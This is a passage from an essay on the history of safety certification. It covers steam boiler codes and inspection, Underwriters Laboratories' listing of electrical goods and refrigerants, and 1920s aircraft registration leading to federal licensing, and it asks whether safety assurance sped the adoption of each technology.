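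A better test would compare explosion rates among insured and uninsured boilers of the same type and age. Fitch's closest comparison is with railroad locomotives, which were mostly uninsured and had "excessively heavy" accident and loss ratios. But locomotive boilers operated in harsher conditions than factory boilers, so insurance may explain little of the difference. Fitch also reports that locomotive explosions fell noticeably after the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, began requiring its approval of their design, construction and inspection. This is evidence in favor of inspection, though the federal government required it, not private insurers.

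As in Britain, the owners who bought insurance may also have been the more careful ones. Even good care did not prevent every explosion. American Machinist reported that a Hartford inspector named Shields died when a boiler in Rochester, New York, exploded without warning less than five minutes after he entered the boiler room. The boiler had passed an internal inspection some time before.

### Brockton and the first state rules

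Hartford also issued standards for building boilers in 1888, and the American Boiler Manufacturers Association adopted them the next year as the Uniform Steam Boiler Specifications, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. Makers could still sell boilers that didn't meet the standards.

The number of boiler explosions stayed roughly level through the 1880s. Hartford counted 170 in 1880, which killed 259 people, in figures reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Babcock & Wilcox, a boiler maker with its own designs to sell, gave 198 explosions for 1887 in *Steam* and called the ten-year average about the same. In 1889, 180 explosions killed 304 people. Owners were installing more boilers throughout the decade, so the risk per boiler was probably falling before any state had an effective construction code, even though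 typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion and the fire that followed killed 58 people and injured 117. C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford, saw no sign of carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Hartford sold inspections, so it had an interest in this explanation, but Roberts may have been right. If so, another inspection would not have prevented the disaster, but a rule about how to build the boiler might have.

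According to ASME, a second shoe factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, led the governor to demand action in his inaugural address. Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules, whose first three pages of rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for parts such as rivets. Ahern dates the state's boiler act to 1907, while ASME gives 1909. Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", and ASME helped overcome their resistance.

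The Massachusetts rules did not prevent every fatal explosion. In December 1910 a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield exploded and killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

### One code, then one stamp

Ohio wrote its own boiler law in 1911, and Michigan and other states and cities followed. A maker whose boilers met one state's rules could not assume that they were legal in another. C. E. Gorton, who chaired the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, told a meeting of inspectors that he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.

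According to ASME, Edward Meier proposed a single code in 1911, when he was president of both ASME and a boiler company. Brennan lists eight men on the committee that wrote it, including two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. The chairman, John Stevens, had sat on the Massachusetts board. ASME published the code in 1915 as the 1914 edition, a book of 114 small pages.

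Some engineers and company officials called the code too regulatory or too complicated, and some manufacturers opposed its limits on steam pressure. Several railroad managers wanted inspection requirements different from those for stationary boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in boiler manufacturing, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest against "state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company and others. Parker had a stake in the outcome, but so did the manufacturers on the committee. (In the later Hydrolevel case, the Supreme Court held ASME liable after volunteers used an interpretation of the boiler code against a competitor.)

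States adopted the code at different speeds. Wisconsin adopted its own rules in December 1914 and amended them within a year to match ASME's more closely, according to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1957). ASME reports that 49 states and every Canadian province eventually adopted parts of the code by law.

A state could still refuse a boiler built to the ASME code elsewhere, because its officials could not know whether a competent inspector had watched the work. The shared code therefore did not create a common market by itself. Engineered Systems' *Data Reports Preserving the Boiler Industry's Past and Registering the Future*, a trade magazine article that largely gives the inspectors' view, describes boilers bearing many different local stamps, each valid only in the place that issued it.

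The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors dates its founding to 2 December 1919, when Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors formed it to bring about "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector commissioned by the board checked the boiler during construction, and from 1921 the maker could file a report on it with the board. Participating states then accepted the boiler without further requirements. Filing cost 25 cents to $3, depending on the boiler's horsepower. By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors and authorized 75 manufacturers to register boilers, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

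By then private and public work were closely mixed. ASME's volunteers wrote the code, but no one had to follow it until a legislature or state board required it. Massachusetts still works this way. Its General Laws, in *Duties of Board of Boiler Rules* (2021), let the state board write its own rules or adopt those of "a recognized engineering organization", and the rules have the force of law once the state fire marshal files them with the state secretary. Public officials founded the National Board as an organization outside any one government. Insurers' staff still did much of the inspecting. Under a bill before the Maine Legislature, for example, the state would examine and certify an insurer's inspectors, and the insurer would pay them.

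The period from 1866 to about 1907 is therefore the cleanest American test of private certification. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* noted in 1869 that most states had some kind of inspection law, but one so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". Most owners of factory boilers could therefore choose whether to buy serious inspection. Once states enforced the code, buyers in those states could no longer legally choose a boiler that failed it, so later sales are weak evidence of how certification affected buyers' confidence.

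### Buyers' trust or a wider market

There is little sign that fear of explosions kept people from buying boilers, so the code probably did little to spread steam by reassuring buyers. HSB's history describes factory managers of the 1850s and 1860s who assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two. If 180 of 100,000 boilers exploded each year, a boiler that ran for twenty years had roughly a 3.5% chance of exploding. Owners accepted that risk, or never calculated it, and kept installing boilers.

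After Brockton the alarm came mainly from the public and the governor. Workers and neighbors had good reason to fear boilers, but they didn't decide whether to buy them. Without the Massachusetts rules, more disasters might have led to much harsher laws. Manufacturers who complained of interference evidently didn't think they needed protection from such laws.

There is better evidence that the code helped by letting manufacturers sell one design in many states. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction* describes separate state codes as difficult and expensive for manufacturers to meet. The only objection it records from when California was considering the ASME code came from western boiler makers, who worried that eastern firms would dominate the market.

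The western makers' worry made economic sense. Suppose adapting a design to one set of rules costs $500. A firm that sells 20 boilers in each of ten states with different rules spends $5,000, or $25 a boiler, and a common code cuts this to $2.50. A firm that sells 20 boilers in California alone spends $25 a boiler either way. Uniform rules make boilers cheaper for buyers on the whole, but they help national firms far more than local ones. The western makers were objecting to competition from firms whose boilers were just as safe as their own.

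Engineered Systems likewise credits the National Board's founders with encouraging sales across state lines, though it gives no sales figures. The effect is of unknown size and may have been modest, since the rules affected only part of a steam plant's cost.

The code's effect on sales also depends on what it is compared with. Most of the barriers it removed were ones that states had created after 1907 in the name of safety. A single code almost certainly made boilers easier to sell than a patchwork of state codes did, but it may have made them harder to sell than in the open market of 1900, when makers faced few rules. States could in principle have given makers much the same access by agreeing to accept each other's boilers, without changing any technical requirements.

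The states probably needed some assurance before they would agree to that. Myers promised that no state need fear "a counterfeit code boiler" if the boiler carried the board's stamp. So trust helped open the market, but the people who needed reassuring were chief inspectors in other states, who could keep a boiler out.

### Better boilers and central power stations

Good figures for explosions and installed steam power before and after 1915 are scarce, and simply comparing the two periods would mislead anyway, because boilers were changing. According to Brennan's chronology, steel replaced wrought iron, joints between plates became stronger, and early water-tube boilers appeared, all before 1900. In a water-tube boiler, the water runs through many narrow tubes instead of filling one large shell, so a single failure usually releases less energy. Still, Fitch reports that seven water-tube boilers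 exploded at once at a traction company in St. Louis in 1903.

Brennan dates both the first welded drum for a power boiler and the first welded drum certified under the code to the 1930s. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* dates the society's rules for qualifying welders and welding methods to 1937. These dates suggest that makers with a working product did not wait long for approval, though some might have tried welding earlier if no code had existed. The first boiler to run at 1,800 pounds per square inch, more than twenty times the typical pressure of 1890, also dates from the 1930s. The early limits on pressure may have hurt those who opposed them, but they did not stop engineers from later using much higher pressures.

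Meanwhile, individual boilers were becoming more powerful. Fitch noted that a plant that once had two boilers of 200 horsepower or three of 125 might now install a single one of 400 or 500, and some units exceeded 2,000. Replacing three boilers with one would tend to reduce the number of explosions even if the risk per boiler stayed the same. It would also make steam appear to be in decline when measured by the number of boilers.

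Electricity also distorts the count. The first American central power station opened before 1900, and the first steam-turbine electric plant opened in 1903. A factory owner who scrapped an old basement boiler and bought current from a power company removed the danger to the workers upstairs. But the power company often generated that current with a far larger coal-fired boiler, so the factory still depended on steam.

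## Electrical goods and Underwriters Laboratories

Advocates of certification cite the history of electrical goods and Underwriters Laboratories (UL) more than any other case. Switching from steam to electric power removed one hazard from a factory but added another, because badly insulated wires could start fires inside walls. A fire in one building could also spread down a street that the same few companies insured, so fire insurers took an interest in wiring almost as soon as it went on sale. In 1894 some of them backed a small testing laboratory in Chicago, which became UL. Over the next fifty years, electricity went from a novelty to something most American homes had.

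### Wiring rules and the Chicago fair

The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, issued rules for electrical installations in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. A British society of telegraph and electrical engineers wrote its own rules on fire risk the next year. More American groups followed, and by the mid-1890s an electrician could satisfy one set of rules while breaking another. In 1896 insurers, engineers and electrical companies met to merge the rules. They sent a draft to more than 1,200 people in the United States and Europe, and the result became the National Electrical Code of 1897. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, adopted it in place of its own rules. Two years later the Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, a group of mutual insurers that covered factories, printed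 it in their *Rules for Installing Electric Light and Power Apparatus*.

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers in the early 1890s, wanted a laboratory to test electrical goods before they went on sale. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, his employer turned the idea down.

At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, miles of untried wiring ran through buildings made of plaster and jute, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought Merrill to Chicago to inspect the wiring and exhibits, then wrote the policies, at least partly because of his work. The fair's managers had also strengthened the fire brigade and the water supply.

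This is the clearest example in the electrical record of safety assurance removing an obstacle to adoption, and it was insurers who needed the assurance. Visitors needed little reassurance. Some 27 million came to the fair, and the electric lights were one of the main attractions. Accounts differ on how safe the lights were. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair ran without a major electrical fire, while Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) says fires from lamps and wiring were common. Both could be true if the fires were small.

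Merrill opened his laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago, with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organizations. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, was on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it neither burned nor absorbed water. Merrill found it didn't burn but did absorb water, so it was unsuitable as electrical insulation. In 1895 he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

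Asbestos is also one of the few products whose spread Underwriters Laboratories credits partly to its own work. According to its history, the laboratory and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The material resisted fire as well as they thought, but it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it while mining, manufacturing or removing it. If the history is right, testing sped adoption here by giving builders confidence in asbestos, although nobody had tested for its worst danger.

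### How a product won and kept its listing

A manufacturer first applied in writing and described the device. The laboratory replied with the number and sizes of samples it wanted, or sent engineers to the factory, at the maker's expense, if the machine was too big to ship. The engineers then overheated, dropped, corroded or overloaded the samples, depending on the product. Tests took from ten days to six months and averaged one month in 1916. A council of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance men, reviewed the findings.

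About half of the products submitted to Underwriters Laboratories failed its tests. The maker paid the same fee either way, according to *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942), a decision by the federal Board of Tax Appeals on whether the laboratory owed income tax. The laboratory reported a failure only to the maker, who could change the product and resubmit it. Shoppers therefore couldn't tell a lamp that had failed from one that nobody had submitted.

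If the product passed, the laboratory sent a card describing it to subscribers, who numbered about 250 by the late 1930s, and later added the product to a published list. The first list appeared in 1898, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. At first, a listing gave little assurance about goods made after the test. In 1905 Merrill began regularly visiting a fire extinguisher factory, and the next year the laboratory started selling labels for individual products made under its inspection.

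Rubber-covered wire shows why factory visits mattered. The rubber's ingredients made a standard specification hard to apply, and manufacturers and the laboratory argued about it for five years. They settled on factory inspection and a label on the wire, according to the Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*.

By the 1920s a maker had to accept some form of continuing inspection to stay on the laboratory's list. Some goods had to be retested at least once a year. For labelled goods, a local inspector followed a handbook written for that product, checked the first lot and returned regularly. The maker bought the labels from the laboratory at a price that depended on how much inspection the product needed. A maker who stopped paying immediately lost both the listing and the labels, according to *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*.

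The National Board of Fire Underwriters gave Underwriters Laboratories roughly $300,000 altogether, much of it for a fireproof headquarters and early running costs. Its support ended in 1916 or 1917, depending on the account, and the laboratory then relied on manufacturers' fees, which came to $1.8 million in 1937. Insurers still kept control. In the late 1930s, thirteen of the laboratory's fifteen trustees were officers of fire insurance companies, one managed the National Board, and one was the laboratory's president.

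So manufacturers paid for the tests, but the people in charge worked for companies that would have to pay for fires. The laboratory still had some incentive to be lenient, because a failed product brought in only one fee, while an approved product brought in inspection and label fees for years. The failure rate of one half suggests that the laboratory resisted, but the figure seems to date from around the time insurers stopped funding it, so it may be weak evidence of later practice.

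The laboratory argued that it was a charitable or scientific body and owed no income tax. It lost before the tax board and again on appeal, in the Seventh Circuit's *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943). In a passage that Underwriters Laboratories reprints, the appeal judges called its work "science for the sake of business". They accepted that a listing helped a maker sell to the public. This gives only limited support to the argument that safety enables adoption, because a listed iron can outsell an unlisted one without more households buying irons.

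### From a voluntary label to a condition of sale

The laboratory had no legal power, and insurers were the first to give its lists practical force. They kept cabinets of its cards in their offices and inspection bureaus, where an inspector could check whether a building's switches and sockets were listed. An owner with unlisted fittings might have to replace them or pay a higher premium.

Cities then gave the wiring code the force of law. In *Technology as Freedom*, a history of how American homes got electricity and appliances, Tobey (1997) cites the electrical codes of Pasadena (1922) and Bakersfield (1923) in California, which required every installation to meet the National Electrical Code. City inspectors had no laboratories of their own, and many municipal departments kept the same cards as the insurers.

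These rules covered wiring and fittings better than appliances, which people bought in shops and plugged in at home after the inspector had left. In 1928, seventeen New York department stores joined insurers and electrical inspectors in a program to remove unsafe electrical goods from their shelves. In the same decade, Los Angeles and Portland passed ordinances requiring every electrical product sold in the city to be listed by Underwriters Laboratories, which made a nominally voluntary listing mandatory there. By 1933, forty communities, most of them in western states, had banned the sale of unsafe appliances.

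In 1917 Merrill warned the insurers that an antitrust suit could do millions of dollars of damage to the laboratory's reputation, and he wanted to play down its connection with them.

The cost of testing must have burdened small makers most. In 1926 Americans could choose among 95 makes of household refrigerator. Many of the companies sold fewer than 25 machines a year, whereas Frigidaire, the largest maker, had installed 35,000 by 1925. This burden may not have slowed adoption much. Tobey argues that refrigerators could become cheap only once a few companies built them in large numbers, and there is no sign that testing fees drove the small ones out.

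Use of the label grew from 50 million a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. These figures don't measure the spread of listed appliances, because the laboratory also labelled wire, fire hose and roofing. The ordinances came late enough that the typical American could still buy an unlisted iron or vacuum cleaner through most of the 1920s. The decade is therefore the best period for studying whether households waited for a safety mark before buying appliances.

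### Fear of electricity, and of breakdowns

In 1889, after overhead wires had killed several people in New York, newspapers ran headlines about "electric murder", and some residents were so afraid of electricity that they refused to have wires even for a doorbell. Gas companies encouraged the alarm, as did Thomas Edison, who sold direct current and wanted the city to ban his rivals' alternating current. The city had dangerous wires cut down, and much of New York went back to gas and candles until the electric companies put their lines underground.

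Advocates of certification warn about this kind of backlash, and it did interrupt the use of electric light. But the city government dealt with it by regulating wires in the street, five years before Merrill opened his laboratory, and electric lighting then resumed its growth.

Wernick writes that UL's testing "helped allay public suspicions and fears of electricity", but gives no figures or testimony from buyers to support this. By the 1920s the laboratory's staff were complaining that Americans were too careless. Alvah Small, a vice president and later its president, said in 1922 that the country had burned nearly $500 million of property the year before "in a light-hearted, casual way". Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), whose copyright the laboratory held, described the use of electricity and its dangers as growing together. The laboratory also campaigned against "home brew" wiring,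 such as extensions that householders had made from lamp cord. People who wired their homes this way were probably not avoiding appliances for fear of fire.

The public may have been relaxed about electricity because insurers' rules had already made it fairly safe. That would explain some of the confidence in house wiring, but it fits irons less well. According to Wernick, early electric irons often started fires, and the laboratory did not list one until 1926. Yet by April 1922 there were 60 irons for every 100 homes with electricity. The 1926 date needs checking against the laboratory's old lists. If it is right, the most popular appliance in America reached most of its potential buyers before the laboratory listed one.

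Buyers had good reason to distrust appliances, mainly because they broke. A service company in Jackson, Michigan, answered 1,440 calls in six years about the 450 refrigerators it serviced, or about one call per machine every two years. In August 1923, Detroit's electric company repaired 13,392 cords for electric irons. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electric company, told an industry meeting in 1926 that lack of standardization had been "a large factor" in holding appliances back because it kept prices up.

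Buyers could learn little from a safety label about how well an appliance would work, and they needed a different certificate for that. Popular Electronics explained to its readers that the label on a radio meant it was very unlikely to set the house on fire, not that it would play well. Similarly, a refrigerator could pass every safety test and still stop cooling. Safety and reliability did overlap, since a frayed cord is both a nuisance and a fire risk, and endurance tests must have weeded out some flimsy goods. The label may have helped sales a little in this way.

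### Irons, vacuum cleaners and the wires behind them

Tobey estimated the number of appliances in use from yearly sales, allowing for old ones that wore out. The figures below are appliances per 100 homes, so a home with two irons counts twice.

| Appliance | Homes counted | 1922 | 1929 | 1933 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | All | 26.6 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 66.9 |
| Iron | With electricity | 60.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
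| Vacuum cleaner | All | 13.5 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 40.5 |
| Vacuum cleaner | With electricity | 30.4 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 49.7 |
| Refrigerator | All | 0.1 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 40.2 |
| Refrigerator | With electricity | 0.1 | 6.2 | 21.2 | 49.3 |

Vacuum cleaner ownership across all homes more than doubled between 1922 and 1929, while label use also rose sharply. But based on the table, the share of homes with electricity grew from about 44% to 74% over the same years. If ownership in homes with electricity had stayed at 30.4 per 100, new connections alone would have raised the overall figure from 13.5 to about 22 per 100, roughly 60% of the actual increase.

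Certification may have helped more homes get connected, since insurers were more willing to cover a wired house if they trusted the wiring. Tobey says that the drafters of the 1897 code hoped to promote electrification by reducing fires. A single code also meant that manufacturers and electricians didn't have to follow several. Both effects are plausible but unquantified. Other factors also increased connections, including state regulators who required electric companies to extend service to homes even where it lost money. As late as 1930, 40% of the private companies' household customers used too little electricity to be profitable.

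Tobey examines at length why families with electricity still bought so few appliances. He lists debt, unreliable machines, poor repair service, renting, competition from older technologies and a preference for paying for services, but not fear of fire or shock. Households had already borrowed heavily to buy cars. A family could send its washing to a commercial laundry and have ice, milk and vegetables delivered to the door. Tenants had little reason to improve their landlord's wiring. Appliance buyers were mainly the richest fifth of households, and manufacturers who sold to them saw little need to cut prices.

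If fear of electricity had strongly slowed the adoption of vacuum cleaners, it should also have slowed the adoption of radios, which used the same sockets. Radios that ran on house current went on sale in late 1925. By 1933 Americans had bought more than 24 million radios of all kinds, enough for every home with electricity, while vacuum cleaners had reached fewer than half of those homes. *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (Bowden and Offer, 1994) found the same pattern in both the United States and Britain. Appliances for entertainment spread faster than appliances for housework, which did little to shorten working hours at home.

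The evidence about price is more direct. In 1922 the electric company in Hartford, Connecticut, replaced its flat rate with a fixed monthly charge based on the size of the home and a lower price for each unit of electricity. The share of its household customers who used more than 480 kilowatt-hours a year rose from 10% in 1921 to nearly 34% in 1928. Use was also growing elsewhere, so the increase wasn't entirely due to the new rates, but other companies found the result convincing enough to copy them.

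Changes in retailing may have mattered too. Oklahoma and Kansas barred electric companies from selling appliances in 1931 because the companies dominated the trade but put little effort into it. Oklahomans bought 2,085 washing machines in 1930 and 5,487 in 1932, one of the worst years of the Depression. Falling prices also contributed to the increase, since national prices for washers dropped by about 44% over those two years.

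None of these histories isolates the effect of safety assurance. A researcher might be able to do so using the sales ordinances, by comparing appliance sales in Los Angeles before and after its ordinance with sales in a similar city that had none, adjusting for prices and new electrical connections.

### What the wiring code cost

The National Electrical Code also made appliances harder to use, at least for a while. Its 1920 edition allowed no more than sixteen lamp sockets on a circuit and set a low limit on the power of small motors. To comply as cheaply as possible, builders put in one circuit and a few ceiling lights. Families then unscrewed a bulb and plugged the iron into the lamp socket, which could overheat the wiring and start a fire. The drafters evidently saw that a rule written for lighting was encouraging this practice. The 1923 edition allowed more outlets on each circuit, which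 lowered the cost of wiring, and recommended separate wall outlets for appliances.

Even under the new edition, an electric range needed its own circuit with heavier wire, a switch, a warning lamp and special fuses. In 1922 about 80% of American homes had either no electricity or wiring fit only for lights, and in 1932 the figure was still 63%. *Electrical World*, a trade journal, estimated in 1931 that bringing an average substandard house up to a minimum standard would cost $70, including light fixtures. The average refrigerator advertised in Riverside, California, in 1929 cost $268, so rewiring could add about a quarter to the cost of buying one.

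Only part of that $70 is a cost of the code. Thin wires overheat whatever the rules say, and a careful owner would have replaced them anyway. Still, the expense discouraged people. Before its change of rates in 1922, the Hartford company had offered cheaper electricity to customers who installed heavier wiring, and only 500 of its 15,000 households did so. (A later dispute over plastic conduit raised the question of whether the code's committees kept out cheaper materials.)

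Britain provides a rough comparison. Its engineers issued wiring rules in 1882, almost as early as the New York insurers, yet British homes acquired appliances much later. The Daily Beast's *American Household Gadget Exceptionalism*, drawing on Bowden and Offer, reports that half of American households had a refrigerator by 1938 and that Britain took thirty years longer to reach the same point. (Tobey estimates that 40% of all American homes and 49% of those with electricity had one in 1940, so the 1938 figure may cover only homes with electricity.) Early private rules were evidently not enough for fast adoption. But electricity was more expensive in Britain, which began to build a national grid only after 1926, so the gap is weak evidence of what American product labels achieved.

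### The refrigerator

The refrigerator looks like the strongest case for the argument, because its danger was real, well publicized and then largely removed. Most early household models cooled with sulfur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia, all poisonous. Sulfur dioxide smells so sharp that people usually noticed a leak and got out. Methyl chloride is much harder to detect, and in 1929 leaks killed a number of people in Chicago apartments.

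Thomas Midgley and other chemists working for General Motors, which owned Frigidaire, announced a substitute refrigerant in 1930. It was neither flammable nor toxic at ordinary concentrations, and it went on sale as Freon. Underwriters Laboratories exposed guinea pigs to the common refrigerants and put Freon in its least toxic class. By the usual estimate, the share of American households with an electric refrigerator rose from about 8% in 1930 to about 40% in 1940.

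The timing only partly fits the account in which a safety problem held back the electric refrigerator until chemists solved it and an independent laboratory confirmed the solution. Tobey includes a better refrigerant among the inventions that made the household machine practical, but says that electric refrigerators began to flood the market in 1929, a year before Midgley's announcement. Ownership tripled between 1929 and 1933, just after the Chicago deaths and during the Depression. Manufacturers also kept selling sulfur dioxide machines for much of the 1930s, and families kept buying them. The danger may have put off some buyers, but not enough to stop ownership from rising very rapidly.

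Meanwhile, refrigerators were improving. In the mid-1920s household voltage in some places fell as low as 70 volts, too weak to run the motor, and dealers had to service many refrigerators before installing them. By the early 1930s makers had more efficient motors and could ship finished refrigerators straight from the factory. Average prices fell by about a third over two years, dropping 24% in 1932 and another 13% in 1933.

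In 1933 the federal government set up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that sold cheap electricity in one of the poorest parts of the country and pressed manufacturers to design low-priced appliances for its customers. Some appliance prices fell to half their 1932 level. From 1934 the government also insured home improvement loans under Title I, and Tobey finds that nearly half of those loans went toward electric refrigerators. New Deal housing programs also improved the wiring in many homes. Among homes that could run a refrigerator, ownership rose from 14 per 100 in 1929 to 70 per 100 in 1940.

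Freon, cheaper machines, cheap loans, better wiring and the economic recovery all arrived within about five years, so national ownership figures are too coarse to separate their effects. Differences between households are slightly more informative. In Austin, Texas, in 1935, 15% of all households had an electric refrigerator, compared with half of families with incomes of $3,000. A refrigerant leak was as dangerous to rich families as to poor ones, so a gap this wide suggests that income limited adoption.

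A better test would compare sales of Freon and sulfur dioxide models of similar size and price in the same city. If fear had been holding buyers back, the Freon models should have sold much faster or at higher prices. Even that difference would mostly reflect the value of a safer chemical. To find what the laboratory added, one would also need to know how many buyers, dealers or city officials would have doubted General Motors' claim that Freon was safe.

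## Aircraft in the 1920s: private certification gives way to federal law

Underwriters Laboratories also tried to certify airplanes and pilots while Americans were buying electric irons without waiting for its label, but it gave up after four years. In 1926 Congress required certification for planes and pilots that crossed state lines. Most of the industry welcomed the law, and commercial flying then grew very quickly.

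### Registering planes and pilots

Around 1920, insurers judged pilots mainly by a "pilot's statement", which the pilot wrote himself. According to a 1922 article quoted in UL's *Safety Takes Flight*, many pilots overstated their flying hours or left out accidents, and insurers had no way to check. In July 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association, a group of insurance companies, resolved to use UL's services. From July 1921 its members agreed not to insure a plane against fire, theft or collision until UL had registered it.

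To register with the laboratory, pilots reported their flying hours, training, war service, stunt flying and accidents, passed a medical examination and named two people in aviation who could vouch for them. Rudolph Schroeder, a former Army test pilot who ran the scheme, wrote to both references. A registration lasted twelve months, and the laboratory suspended it immediately after a crash.

Registering a plane involved much less. The owner paid $5, described the plane and named its maker and pilot, and received an identification mark that lasted for the life of the plane. Registration didn't test whether the plane was safe, so in 1922 the laboratory added an airworthiness certificate, valid for a year. An engineer inspected the structure and machinery and filled in a 17-page report. The pilot then flew the plane and recorded its speed, oil pressure and water temperature, while the engineer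 stayed on the ground for his own safety and watched. The trade magazine Aviation Week (1922) reported that by May the laboratory had appointed resident engineers in 32 cities.

The inspectors had little to do. Between 1921 and 1925, by UL's count, the laboratory registered 47 pilots and 44 planes and certified only 11 planes as airworthy. It had roughly three inspectors for every plane it certified. UL's authorized history gives lower registration figures, 39 pilots and 35 planes. The United States had an estimated 1,200 civil pilots in 1921, so the scheme reached about 4% of them at most. At $5 each, the 44 plane registrations brought in $220 over four years.

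### Cheap planes and departing insurers

Like the Manchester boiler inspectors, the laboratory could not stop anyone from using a machine it considered dangerous, and hardly anyone else could either. According to *Airplanes and Safety* (1921), a book by Travelers, one of the main aviation insurers, the only other civilian pilot's license came from an international air sports federation, apart from local rules in a few states and cities. The laboratory's mark therefore mattered only to owners who wanted insurance.

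Insurers soon stopped offering insurance on the planes themselves. In *Aircraft Insurance*, a 1928 paper for actuaries, Sweeney calls 1919 to 1921 "disastrous" years in which some companies paid out twice what they collected in premiums. The underwriters' association practically disbanded. Travelers kept selling liability insurance, but Sweeney describes insurance on the planes as a "deserted" field until 1926. The association had required registration for that insurance, so most owners no longer had a reason to register.

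The policies had not been very attractive anyway. Many of those written between 1919 and 1921 required the plane to stay within gliding distance of its airfield, which ruled out flying to another city. Aviation Week (1922) reported in January that insurers kept raising their rates and narrowing their coverage, and that the industry was demanding an explanation.

The owners who most needed inspection had the least use for insurance. After the war, the government sold old military planes for a few hundred dollars each, and young "gypsy" pilots bought them to sell rides from whatever field they could find. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* summarizes a report on 1922 by the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association. Established companies operated half of the country's 1,200 civil planes and had 12 accidents, with 7 people injured. The gypsies had 122 accidents,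 with 100 injured. If the gypsies flew the other half of the planes, they had about 20 accidents per 100 planes, compared with 2 for the companies.

The chamber represented the established companies, and its comparison did not adjust for how the planes were used. Travelers noted that most accidents happened at landing fields, and a pilot who sells short rides takes off and lands far more often than one who flies between cities. But a tenfold difference is large, so poor maintenance and inexperience probably account for much of it.

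Insurers also had little to gain from inspecting such cheap planes. In 1928 one underwriter thought fire insurance should never cost less than 3% of a plane's value. At that rate, a new $60,000 airliner would bring in $1,800 in premiums, but a $500 surplus plane would bring in $15, too little to pay an engineer to fill in a 17-page report.

Evidence on whether the public trusted flying is mixed. Travelers wrote in 1921 that the public remembered the many accidents in the newspapers and was "strongly disposed to question" flying as a way to travel. TIME complained that the public instead seemed to accept every machine as airworthy and every pilot as skilled. According to Aviation Week, civil aircraft carried 275,000 passengers and flew 6.5 million miles in 1921, or about 24 miles of flying per passenger. Most of these trips were presumably short pleasure flights, and people may well have been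 willing to risk those but not long journeys.

If TIME was right about the passengers, they bought rides from gypsy fliers because they did not know how dangerous the rides were. In that case, a reliable safety mark would have prevented injuries, but it might also have reduced the number of people who flew.

### The industry's case for a federal law

Travelers argued that before aircraft could be widely used, the country would need many more landing fields, airways with lighthouses and radio stations, and "uniform and stringent laws" on pilots and planes. This is close to the argument that safety enables adoption, except that Travelers wanted the government to provide the assurance. Travelers also had a commercial interest, since it hoped flying would become an attractive business for insurers.

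In January 1923, Aviation Week (1923) wrote that every organization directly concerned with aeronautics had called for federal regulation, while few people outside the field cared. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this claim not quite accurate. The magazine had doubts by December 1925, when Aviation Week (1925) discussed its recent warning that strict regulation might seriously affect the development of commercial flying.

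Established companies had two reasons to want a law. If gypsy fliers' crashes frightened customers away from everyone, grounding these fliers would help the whole industry. It would also remove competitors who paid a few hundred dollars for a plane and spent little on repairs. The chamber's plea to Congress, which accompanied its accident figures, fits both motives equally well.

They also wanted things that no laboratory could supply. Downs says that airlines in 1925 faced public skepticism, inadequate aircraft, a lack of liability insurance and a complete lack of airports and airways. (Sweeney says that Travelers sold liability insurance throughout, so it was evidently scarce rather than absent.) In September 1925 President Coolidge asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead an inquiry, which heard 99 witnesses. Morrow's board found that Europe was ahead in passenger and cargo traffic because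 the United States had so little infrastructure, and it recommended a new bureau in Hoover's department. UL says its own scheme ended for a similar reason, because by 1923 the industry clearly needed airways, airports and traffic laws that could be enforced nationwide.

William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had founded the National Aeronautic Association, wrote much of the House bill. His version covered all flying, but supporters of states' rights objected to federal control of flights within a single state. Coolidge signed a compromise on 20 May 1926. It required everyone who used the airways to obey federal traffic rules, but only planes and pilots in interstate or international commerce needed federal licenses.

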